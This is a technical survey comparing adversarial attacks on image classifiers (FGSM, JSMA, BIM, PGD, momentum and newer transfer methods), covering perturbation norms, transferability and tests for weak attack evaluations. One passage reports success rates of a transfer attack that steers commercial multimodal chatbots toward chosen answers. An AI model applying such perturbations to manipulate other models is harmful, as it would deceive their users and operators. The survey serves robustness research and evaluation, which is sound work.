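FGSM's budget limits how much the brightness of each pixel can change, while JSMA's limits how many pixels can change. Suppose that on the same images, FGSM reaches a 90% success rate at ε = 0.2 and JSMA reaches 90% at 40 pixels. To tell which attack made the smaller changes, we have to measure both with the same norm, and the answer depends on which norm we choose.

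### Why sizes in different norms can't share an axis

Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit. 32 of its weights have size 0.1, the other 752 have size 0.01, and it classifies an image correctly with a margin of 2. FGSM lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 32 × 0.1 + 752 × 0.01 = 10.72, so it reaches the decision boundary at ε = 2/10.72 = 0.187. A saliency attack changes only pixels with large weights. Moving one of these pixels across its full range lowers the margin by 0.1, so the attack needs to change 20 pixels to reach the boundary.

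| Norm | FGSM: 784 pixels changed by 0.187 | Saliency attack: 20 pixels changed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.187 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| ℓ1 | 146 | 20 |
| ℓ0 | 784 | 20 |

FGSM's perturbation is five times smaller than JSMA's under ℓ∞ and seven times larger under ℓ1. FGSM finds the smallest perturbation that works under ℓ∞, which is 0.187, and JSMA finds the smallest under ℓ1 and ℓ0, which is 20 in both norms. Under ℓ2 the two perturbations are close in size, but a change proportional to the weights reaches the boundary with a smaller length of 3.2.

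The example assumes that every pixel can move as far as the attack requires, but on real digits many can't, because a black pixel can't get darker. Suppose half the pixels of each kind are already at the limit in the useful direction. FGSM then needs ε = 0.373 on the remaining 392 pixels. The saliency attack has only 16 pixels with large weights left to change, so it also needs 40 with small weights, 56 in total. The ℓ2 sizes become 7.4 for FGSM and 7.5 for the saliency attack, so FGSM now has the smaller ℓ2 size, reversing the earlier order even though the weights are the same.

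### Converting sizes between norms

If a perturbation changes k values and the largest change is m, its ℓ2 size is between m and m√k, and its ℓ1 size is between m and mk. It reaches the upper bounds when every changed value moves by the same amount. FGSM does this if no pixel hits its limit, so on an image with n values its ℓ2 size is ε√n and its ℓ1 size is εn. For JSMA with full-range changes, the corresponding sizes are √k and k.

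JSMA's perturbation is as large as FGSM's when JSMA changes k = ε²n pixels under the ℓ2 norm, or k = εn pixels under the ℓ1 norm.

| FGSM's ε on MNIST | JSMA pixels with the same ℓ2 size | JSMA pixels with the same ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 157 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 235 |
| 0.4 | 125 | 314 |

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 answers differ by a factor of 1/ε, so they are furthest apart at small budgets. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the equivalent is 3 colour values under ℓ2 and 96 under ℓ1. No fixed conversion would let us draw both attacks' curves on one axis.

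We can save every successful perturbation, compute its size in all four norms, and draw one chart per norm. Each curve is a lower bound on the ideal one, whichever norm the attack was built for. On the ℓ∞ chart, JSMA's curve hardly rises until the budget is near 1, and on the ℓ0 chart, FGSM's curve hardly rises until the budget covers most of the image.

### FGSM and JSMA on 500 digits

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) ran both attacks on 500 random MNIST images to compare them with their own search tool. The perturbation sizes cover only successful attacks.

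| Attack and setting | Success | ℓ1 size, as reported | ℓ2 size, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

These sizes are far too small to be ordinary norms and appear to be averages per pixel. One of the paper's examples supports this: JSMA turned a 7 into a 3 in 12 rounds of two pixels each, which changed 24 pixels, or 0.031 of the image, and the reported ℓ1 distance is 0.03. Multiplying the ℓ1 column by 784 and the ℓ2 column by 28 gives ordinary norms. The mean ℓ1 size is then 196 for FGSM at ε = 0.4 and about 16 for JSMA, at similar success rates. The ℓ2 sizes are 9.0 and 3.1.

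In JSMA, θ sets how much a chosen pixel changes in one round, so a pixel chosen in ten rounds with θ = 0.1 still goes from black to white. JSMA's budget is the cap on the number of pixels it can change, which Huang and colleagues set to 100% of the image. Both JSMA rows therefore give the success rate at unlimited size, for two different step sizes. The mean sizes are the same in both rows, which is consistent with this. JSMA's success rate at 0.1 is five times FGSM's, but the two rates are not for the same perturbation budget.

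JSMA may also have had more chances to succeed. It targets one class at a time, and Huang and colleagues note that its running time covers ten classes per image, whereas FGSM made one attempt at each ε.

Under ℓ1, the table does support the weaker conclusion that JSMA with θ = 0.4 succeeded on at least 57% of the images with changes of up to 0.06 per pixel. FGSM at ε = 0.1 made changes of about that size and succeeded on 17.5%. The 57% follows from JSMA's mean of 0.02, which was at most 0.025 before rounding. If more than 42% of its successful changes had been larger than 0.06, the mean would have been higher. The same argument doesn't work under ℓ2, because FGSM's successful changes at ε = 0.1 were smaller than JSMA's.

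### Easy, random and hard targets

Carlini and Wagner tested all three attacks with a chosen target class. They used the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. For FGSM and the iterative attack, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image and counted the attack as successful however large that ε was. The table gives each attack's success rate and, in brackets, the mean perturbation size of its successes, measured in ℓ∞ on the 0–1 scale for FGSM and the iterative attack and in ℓ0 for JSMA.

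| Data | Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 100% (0.22) | 42% (0.26) | 0% |
| MNIST | Iterative | 100% (0.14) | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.26) |
| MNIST | JSMA, logits | 100% (20) | 100% (56) | 98% (180) |
| MNIST | JSMA, probabilities | 100% (17) | 100% (45) | 100% (100) |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 99% (0.015) | 51% (0.029) | 1% (0.34) |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative | 100% (0.0078) | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.023) |
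| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, logits | 100% (20) | 100% (58) | 100% (150) |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, probabilities | 100% (25) | 100% (110) | 100% (240) |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| ImageNet | Iterative | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| ImageNet | JSMA, either | counted as 0% | counted as 0% | counted as 0% |

With the easiest target, FGSM succeeds almost as often as the iterative attack. With a random target, it fails on about half the CIFAR-10 images however large ε is, and with the hardest target it almost always fails. This is because FGSM moves each image along a single straight line, which often misses the target class's region. The iterative attack and JSMA also need larger changes for hard targets, but they still reach them. FGSM is therefore a poor choice for plotting targeted success rate against perturbation size.

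FGSM's 100% success rate on ImageNet is surprising because its mean perturbation of 0.004 is about one grey level, and Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM failed on about half the images at 16 grey levels on the same architecture. Carlini and Wagner label this column untargeted, but they describe approximating the easiest target by trying 100 random classes per image and keeping the best result. FGSM would then have had 100 directions to try per image, compared with one in Kurakin and colleagues' test. A 2% success rate on random targets means about two successes in 100 tries, so success on nearly every image is at least possible. The extra tries could explain the high success rate, but they don't obviously explain why one grey level was enough.

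The CIFAR-10 sizes for the easiest target also slightly understate the change needed to fool the network on images it classifies correctly, because its accuracy was 80% and an image that it already misclassifies needs no change. If a fifth of the images count as zero, the iterative attack's mean over the rest is about 0.0098 instead of 0.0078.

JSMA's success rates of zero on ImageNet arise because the search over pairs of pixels is too large to run. Programs that search single pixels do run. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, describe JSMA as picking one pixel at a time, and they collected 1,000 successful JSMA examples on ImageNet with the Foolbox library. Their work gives no success rate to compare with Carlini and Wagner's zero, because they studied how to recover the original label from an adversarial example and selected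 only successful attacks.

With the conversions above, we can also use Carlini and Wagner's table to bound the mean ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes of the perturbations. These are the upper bounds for the iterative attack and JSMA with logits, for a random target, assuming that JSMA's count on CIFAR-10 refers to colour values.

| Data and norm | Iterative, at most | JSMA, at most |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
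| MNIST, ℓ1 | 149 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.78 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 43 | 58 |

The true sizes are smaller than these upper bounds, because some pixels reach the end of their range and others start partway along it. This doesn't matter much for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, where the gap is wide. To match the iterative attack there, JSMA would have to move its 58 values by only about a tenth of their range, but it sets each one to 0 or 1. JSMA probably has the smaller perturbation under ℓ1 on MNIST. The bounds are too close to decide under ℓ2 on MNIST or ℓ1 on CIFAR-10. The iterative attack compares better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST because it needs a far smaller ε there, while JSMA needs about as many changes on both.

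### FGSM and BIM across eight CIFAR-10 models

In their 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy curves for FGSM and BIM on eight CIFAR-10 models, but didn't test JSMA. BIM took 20 steps of 0.15ε, which add up to three times the perturbation limit ε. For both attacks, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The table shows five of the models, with success rates converted from accuracy.

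| Model | Median ℓ∞ size, FGSM | Median ℓ∞ size, BIM | Success at 8/255, FGSM | Success at 8/255, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 77% | 100% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 0.012 | 0.008 | 61% | 96% |
| Ensemble of three networks (ADP) | 0.037 | 0.008 | 40% | 87% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.039 | 0.030 | 36% | 45% |
| Adversarially trained (TRADES) | 0.047 | 0.037 | 28% | 33% |

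BIM is the most successful attack on every model. Its lead is 5 to 9 percentage points on the two adversarially trained networks and 47 on the ensemble. The ensemble and Mądry and colleagues' network both have 56.0% accuracy under FGSM, but under BIM the ensemble's accuracy is 12.2% and the other network's is 48.3%. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have made the two look equally robust.

Unlike results at a single budget, the full curves show that accuracy against the iterative attacks falls to zero on all eight models once the budget is large enough. They also show that the ranking of the two adversarially trained networks depends on the budget, with TRADES the more accurate of the two at 0.05 but the less accurate at 0.15.

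### Comparisons from 2026

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) includes FGSM and PGD results for four image classifiers, of which two are convolutional networks and two are vision transformers. It reports distortion as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure that is higher when the image has changed less. When the PSNR is lower by 20, the typical change per pixel, and so the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, is ten times larger.

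| Model | Success, FGSM | Success, PGD | PSNR, FGSM | PSNR, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77% | 100% | 14.5 | 38.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 35% | 88% | 14.3 | 38.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 42% | 94% | 14.4 | 37.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 39% | 92% | 14.4 | 37.9 |

PGD's perturbations were about 15 times smaller than FGSM's under ℓ2 and fooled the models far more often. The attacks had different budgets, so the gap at any one ε remains unknown. FGSM's much larger budget should have favoured it, but it had a lower success rate on all four models, perhaps partly because very large steps can overshoot.

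The same ranking appears outside ordinary classification. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests attacks on networks that compare two satellite images of a place and label what has changed. FGSM was less effective and more variable than BIM and PGD, which were about equally strong.

Researchers now mostly leave JSMA out of such comparisons. Cinà and colleagues list it among the attacks that AttackBench covers, but it is not one of the six ℓ0 implementations they ran.

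### How far each attack is from the best in its own norm

The strongest of these three attacks can still be weak compared with other attacks. AttackBench scores each attack by how close its success-rate curve comes to the combined curve of every attack tested, where 100% means that the attack always found the smallest known perturbation. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, BIM scored 94.6% and FGSM 62.9%. With no limit on perturbation size, FGSM fooled the models on 97.6% of images, so its low score comes mostly from needing larger perturbations.

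Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, compared PGD and JSMA with a new attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. They tuned each attack's settings and used 1,000 images per model. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, accuracy was 57.1% under PGD and 57.0% under the new attack. On an undefended ResNet-50, the gap was 14 points at a budget of 0.0006. That budget is about a seventh of a grey level, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store.

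JSMA did much worse in its own norm, the number of pixels changed. On an MNIST network trained with defensive distillation, its median untargeted perturbation changed 65 pixels, while the new attack's changed 6. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the medians were 179 and 56. JSMA often failed altogether on defended models. Its untargeted median on Mądry and colleagues' network was also larger than its targeted median of 103 pixels, although any targeted success is also an untargeted success. Either the untargeted run searched poorly or the two medians cover different sets of successes. In both cases, JSMA's curve is a loose upper bound on the number of pixels an attacker needs to change.

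### What the attacks cost to run

The number of passes through the network is a better measure of an attack's computation than running time, which depends as much on the software as on the attack. A forward pass computes the class scores, and a backward pass computes a gradient. In AttackBench's CIFAR-10 runs under ℓ∞, each attack could use at most 2,000 passes per image, including those used to search for the smallest ε.

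| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40 | 20 | 7.9 s |
| BIM (Foolbox) | 999 | 989 | 692 s |
| PGD (AdvLib) | 1,000 | 990 | 282 s |

BIM used 33 times as many passes as FGSM. PGD used as many passes as BIM but took less than half the time, and most of the difference in time must come from the code.

JSMA needs few backward passes. With a random target on CIFAR-10, it changed 58 values on average, which takes 29 rounds. A carefully written program needs two gradients per round, or 58 backward passes in total. The pair search takes most of the computation, covering about 137 million pairs over the whole run on CIFAR-10 and 9 million on MNIST. Producing an untargeted curve by aiming JSMA at all nine wrong classes can take about nine times as much computation.

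Huang and colleagues needed about ten minutes per digit for JSMA. Carlini and Wagner made an existing JSMA program 50 times faster without changing its accuracy, so the ten-minute figure is a poor measure of the method's speed. They refused to publish exact times because their FGSM code processed many images in parallel and their JSMA code didn't.

A comparison can also combine computation and perturbation size into one budget. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) does this with a parameter that weights computation, and concludes that the best attack is an ensemble because no single attack is best at every budget. Scionis and colleagues use a more practical method: they fix the total number of passes and divide them among several attacks, giving passes to whichever attack improves the combined curve most.

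### Which attack leads

Under ℓ∞, the iterative attack has the highest success rate for both targeted and untargeted attacks. FGSM comes close only for untargeted attacks on adversarially trained models. Its main advantage is speed, since computing a whole curve takes only a few dozen passes. FGSM is therefore useful as a quick check before running the iterative attack, and it gives a minimum success rate that the iterative attack should exceed.

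JSMA does best under ℓ0 because the other two attacks change nearly every pixel. It works for targeted attacks on small images, but a newer attack is better for finding how few pixels are enough. JSMA also does best under ℓ1 on MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 results are inconclusive. Under ℓ2, the iterative attack is clearly the best of the three on CIFAR-10, even in its ℓ∞ form. But Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack needed a mean perturbation size of only 0.33 on CIFAR-10 for a random target, so an ℓ2 curve should be measured with an attack built for that norm.

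## Measuring success on a model the attack was not built for

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients can build adversarial examples on another network and try them on that model. In this transfer attack, the network that supplies the gradients is the source, and the model under attack is the victim. Transfer often works because networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. But the strongest attack on the source can transfer worst, and an attack that fools the source on every image may fool the victim on only a fifth of them.

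### Two ways to count a transferred success

Kurakin and colleagues used two measures. The transfer rate covers only images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, and is the share of these that the victim model also misclassifies. The error rate is the share of all attacked images that the victim misclassifies. The transfer rate is relevant to an attacker who tests each image on the source and discards the failures, and the error rate is relevant to one who sends every image.

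The two measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose attack A fools the source on 50 of 100 images, and 30 of those also fool the victim, while none of the other 50 do. Attack B fools the source on all 100, and 40 of them fool the victim. A has the higher transfer rate, 60% against 40%, but B fools the victim on more images, 40 against 30.

Both measures also count some of the victim's ordinary mistakes as successes, because neither excludes images that the victim misclassifies without an attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this in their momentum paper by using only images that all their networks classified correctly. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) selects its 5,000 images in the same way but reports the victim's accuracy instead of a success rate. A success rate that excludes ordinary mistakes often needs images that every victim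 classifies correctly, which makes it awkward to add victims later. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) counts any change in the victim's answer as a success, even if the change corrects a mistake.

### Two copies of the same network

Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting parameters, then attacked each copy with examples built on the other. They used 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images and ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. The ranges below cover attacks in both directions.

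| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65–66% | 56–58% | 52% |
| BIM | 78–79% | 41–46% | 50–51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 99–100% | 13–15% | 32–35% |

Ranking the three attacks by transfer rate reverses their order on the source model. FGSM and BIM have almost equal plain error rates, because BIM's lower transfer rate applies to more images. Excluding the roughly 22% of images that Inception v3 misclassifies even when clean, FGSM fooled the source on about 43% of all images and BIM on about 57%. Multiplying these shares by the transfer rates gives roughly a quarter of all images for each attack.

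The least-likely-class method transfers badly. The victim network's error rate under this attack is 32–35%, only 10 to 13 points above its 22% error rate without an attack.

FGSM still clearly outperforms BIM under the top-5 rule, causing an error rate of 28–29% on the victim model, compared with 17–19% for BIM. BIM therefore often pushes the true class out of first place but leaves it among the five highest-ranked classes.

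The transfer rate rose with ε for every attack Kurakin and colleagues tested. Between ε = 8 and ε = 16, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the victim grew by more than 20%. A likely reason is that the two networks' decision boundaries don't quite coincide. If an image crosses the source's boundary at a perturbation size of 4 but the victim's only at 9, an attack limited to ε = 8 can fool only the source.

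### Momentum breaks the pattern

Dong and colleagues measured transfer between different architectures, also at ε = 16, with ten steps for the iterative attacks. These are the success rates for examples built on Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
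| BIM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

These rates are shares of all 1,000 images. BIM fooled the source on every image, so its transfer rate to Inception v4 is also 22.8%. FGSM's transfer rate is at most 39% (28.2/72.3). Kurakin and colleagues found higher transfer rates between the same two architectures, 47–51% for FGSM and 30–33% for BIM, probably partly because Dong and colleagues excluded every image that the victim misclassified before the attack.

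BIM sometimes transfers better than FGSM. Dong and colleagues' four ordinary networks give twelve pairs of source and victim, and BIM did better in two of them. From Inception v4 to Inception v3, for example, BIM succeeded on 35.8% of images and FGSM on 32.7%. The direction also matters, as BIM succeeded on only 22.8% from Inception v3 to Inception v4.

Momentum, which adds up past gradients to steady the attack's path, roughly doubled BIM's success rate on the other ordinary networks without lowering it on the source model. It helped much less against three networks adversarially trained on examples from several models. The momentum attack built on Inception v3 fooled each of them on at most 15.2% of images.

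### Why iterative attacks can transfer badly

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit by exploiting details of the source's parameters that other networks don't share, but they didn't test the idea. Dong and colleagues developed it by comparing an attack to training, where the image is "trained" on the source and transfer measures how well the result generalises. In their account, BIM easily leaves the image in small regions of high loss specific to the source, and momentum carries it past them.

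The momentum result rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that any attack strong enough to fool the source model on every image must transfer badly. It is compatible with Dong and colleagues' version, which attributes poor transfer to the path the attack takes. They found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it.

Their experiments with several source networks are better evidence for overfitting. They averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the examples on a fourth, holding out each of the four in turn. BIM now beat FGSM on every held-out network, by 72.1% to 45.7% on Inception v3 and by 43.5% to 35.9% on ResNet-152. We would expect this if BIM overfits to a single source network, because adding source networks is like adding training data, which usually reduces overfitting. Momentum still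 helped, raising success on those two networks to 87.9% and 69.6%.

Part of BIM's disadvantage may come from making smaller changes. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16 grey levels. BIM takes ten steps of 1.6 levels, so a pixel that goes up six times and down four ends only 3.2 levels from where it started. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ budget but very different ℓ2 sizes. Dong and colleagues noted that momentum makes the ℓ2 size larger, which may help transfer.

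Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, varied BIM's step size and number of steps separately. Increasing either one made BIM transfer better, and with enough steps it overtook FGSM. With 20 steps of 4/255 and a budget of 16/255, examples built on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.4% of images and Inception v3 on 34.8%.

This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found that BIM's success on other networks fell as they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10. Step size probably explains the difference. Dong and colleagues divided the budget by the number of steps, so extra steps didn't increase the total distance a pixel could move. Zhang and colleagues kept the step size fixed, so extra steps could make up for the distance lost when a pixel changed direction.

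In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, transfer was strongly correlated with the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, but the direction must matter as well. FGSM's perturbation already has close to the largest possible ℓ2 size for its ℓ∞ budget, yet long runs of BIM transfer better.

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detectors, found the same combination of smaller changes and weaker transfer. It tested examples built on a neural network against a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. FGSM had the higher success rate at every budget, peaking at 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for PGD. PGD's perturbations were 21% smaller on average.

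### Transfer success in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks. For the attacks below, they built adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and tested them on twelve other models, five of which had defenses. The last column gives the average over those twelve models.

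| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Average over twelve victims |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.4% |

The first three attacks rank in the same order as in 2017, but the best newer attacks do far better with the same perturbation budget. MEF searches for a perturbation surrounded by others with similarly high loss, so that a small difference between networks is less likely to undo it. OPS computes gradients with random changes to both the image and the way the source model processes it. Such attacks can need much more computation because they compute many gradients for each step.

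Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, so the averages include mistakes that the victim models would have made without an attack. The adversarially trained victim had an error rate of about 40% under each of FGSM, BIM and the momentum attack, and most of those errors would probably have occurred anyway.

Targeted attacks transfer much less easily than untargeted ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, plain BIM with 200 steps reached the chosen class on 92.4% of images on ResNet-50, but on no more than 1% on any of five other networks. Newer methods do much better on undefended victim models. L2T learns which image transformations to use while computing gradients. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it reached the chosen class on 80.5% of images on VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, but on only 0.2% on the adversarially trained victim.

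### The transfer curve

As the perturbation size ε increases, an iterative attack's success rate soon reaches 100% on the model it was built for, but on another model it usually keeps growing over a much wider range of ε. When Dong and colleagues increased ε from 1 to 40, success on ResNet-152 grew roughly linearly for all three attacks, and fastest for the one with momentum. An attacker using momentum could therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller perturbation.

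*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also measured how success rate depends on perturbation size, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, three commercial models that accept both images and text. The attack is designed to steer each model towards a chosen answer. Its success rates on 100 test pairs, averaged over the three models, were as follows.

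| Budget (ℓ∞) | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

A larger perturbation budget raised success far more than extra steps did. At 16/255, going from 300 to 500 steps raised it by 2.3 points, whereas doubling the budget raised it by 20.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead reports a nearly flat curve for medical-image classifiers. At budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, transfer success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for vision transformers. The paper interprets this as evidence that success does not depend on perturbation size. A simpler reading is that the tested range began too high. Unless the models already misclassified very many unaltered images, most of the rise in success must have happened below 2/255.

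*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that researchers have moved from the usual test budget of 16/255 towards 8/255 and even 4/255, because strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16/255. Results at the old budget may not predict which attack is best at the smaller ones. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that several attacks designed to disrupt the features a network recognises, rather than just raise its loss, generally need larger budgets to work well. It also found that momentum attacks transfer worse after too many steps, so the number of steps should be reported along with the budget.

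A transfer curve also needs a stricter counting rule than a white-box curve. Zhang and colleagues note that transfer tests allow only one attempt, so the attacker can't try several sizes or random starts and keep one that works. Each point on the curve should therefore come from one example per image, built for that budget without using the victim model. The attack shouldn't stop as soon as the source model misclassifies the image, because the victim model's decision boundary may lie further away.

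## Checking whether a low success rate is the attack's fault

If an attack fails on most images, either few adversarial examples exist within the budget or the attack missed them. Several quick tests can expose a weak attack by checking for results that couldn't occur if it found an adversarial example wherever one exists. Carlini and colleagues compiled such tests from evaluations that had made useless defenses look strong. They call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, since a useless defense could pass every test, and some of the strongest defenses of the time didn't meet every recommendation. They also suggest running the attack on a similar but undefended model, because if it fails there too, the defense isn't the reason.

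### Removing the limit on perturbation size

With no limit on perturbation size, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so the success rate should reach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack or its settings are at fault. Often the attack takes too few steps to reach the perturbation limit when that limit is raised.

A good attack's success rate also has to reach certain levels at smaller budgets. With pixels between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same solid grey. The model then gives them all the same answer, which is right for only a tenth of them if there are ten equally common classes. A good attack should therefore make the model wrong on at least 90% of images at that budget.

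FGSM can fail this test even when implemented correctly, because it moves along a single line that may never enter a wrong class. JSMA can fail it because it never undoes a change and may run out of pixels. DeepFool, which looks for a small ℓ2 perturbation with no fixed budget, fails it even on undefended networks. Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, ran DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack on six CIFAR-10 networks. The networks still classified between 5% and 10% of the images correctly under DeepFool, and none under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

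DeepFool may have pushed some misclassified images into the right class. On all six networks, the share of correct answers after the attack was smaller than the share of mistakes before it. But this can't explain every correct answer, because an adversarially trained MNIST network classified 4% of digits correctly after the attack, although it had misclassified only 0.7% before.

### Raising the budget

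An attack's success rate shouldn't fall as the perturbation budget grows, because every smaller perturbation is still allowed. Carlini and colleagues treat any fall as a sign of a flawed attack. Fixed-size FGSM is the main exception, since it can overshoot even when implemented correctly. The success rate of an iterative attack with random starts can also fall slightly by chance.

The test has to use the raw result at each budget. If smaller successful perturbations also count, even a flawed attack passes automatically.

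### Comparing one step with many

An iterative attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack. If it does worse, its step size is often wrong. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss for a single image after each step, and trying a smaller step if the loss doesn't mostly move in the attacker's favour.

If the iterative attack does far better than the one-step attack, it passes the test, but the one-step result is a poor measure of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained Inception v3 on ImageNet. Half of the images in each training batch were one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class, with ε varying up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The trained network had the following accuracy under three attacks.

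| ε | One step, least likely class | Iterative, least likely class | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5% | 29.1% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 7.5% | 25.2% |
| 8 | 74.5% | 3.0% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, the one-step attack succeeded on about 5% of the images that the network originally classified correctly, and its iterative version succeeded on 98%. Clean accuracy was 77.6% in the one-step evaluation and 77.4% in the iterative one. On an undefended network, the iterative attack's success rate was 99%. Training had therefore removed hardly any adversarial examples at this budget, but the one-step attack now rarely found them.

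The one-step column also fails the previous test, since accuracy rises slightly between ε = 2 and ε = 8. BIM passes both tests, but beating a one-step attack is easy and doesn't show that an attack is strong. BIM's success rate at ε = 16 is only 70%, so it misses more than a quarter of the images that the least-likely-class attack breaks.

### When the perturbation gives away the label

Kurakin and colleagues found label leaking in a network that was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. A second network, trained and tested with the one-step attack towards the least likely class, was not more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

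| Attack used in both training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM's pattern of plus and minus signs depends on the true label, and the first network had learned to recognise this pattern. A larger ε makes the pattern stronger, which may be why accuracy rises until ε = 8.

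Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. Label leaking disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

Their remedy is to compute FGSM from the label that the network predicts instead of the true one. This removes the hint about the true label on images that the network misclassifies. On images it classifies correctly, the two labels are the same, so neither the perturbation nor the success rate changes. The remedy therefore prevents an implausibly high accuracy but doesn't make FGSM a stronger attack.

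Label leaking can occur even when accuracy under attack stays below clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper and found up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed the leaking because FGSM caused many more errors than the leaking corrected.

### Adding steps and restarts

Doubling the number of steps shouldn't noticeably raise the success rate. If it does, the attack hasn't converged, and the measured rate is too low. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation size of 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although they mention a case that needed a million. They also recommend at least ten random starting points.

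Addepalli and colleagues ran such checks on two versions of their own defense, which trains a network to give similar logits for an image and for a copy with fewer brightness levels. One version penalizes the ℓ2 distance between the two sets of logits, and the other penalizes the ℓ1 distance. The table shows both versions' accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | ℓ2 version | ℓ1 version |
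|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 92.1% |
| FGSM | 50.1% | 68.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 35.7% | 46.8% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 34.4% | 35.9% |

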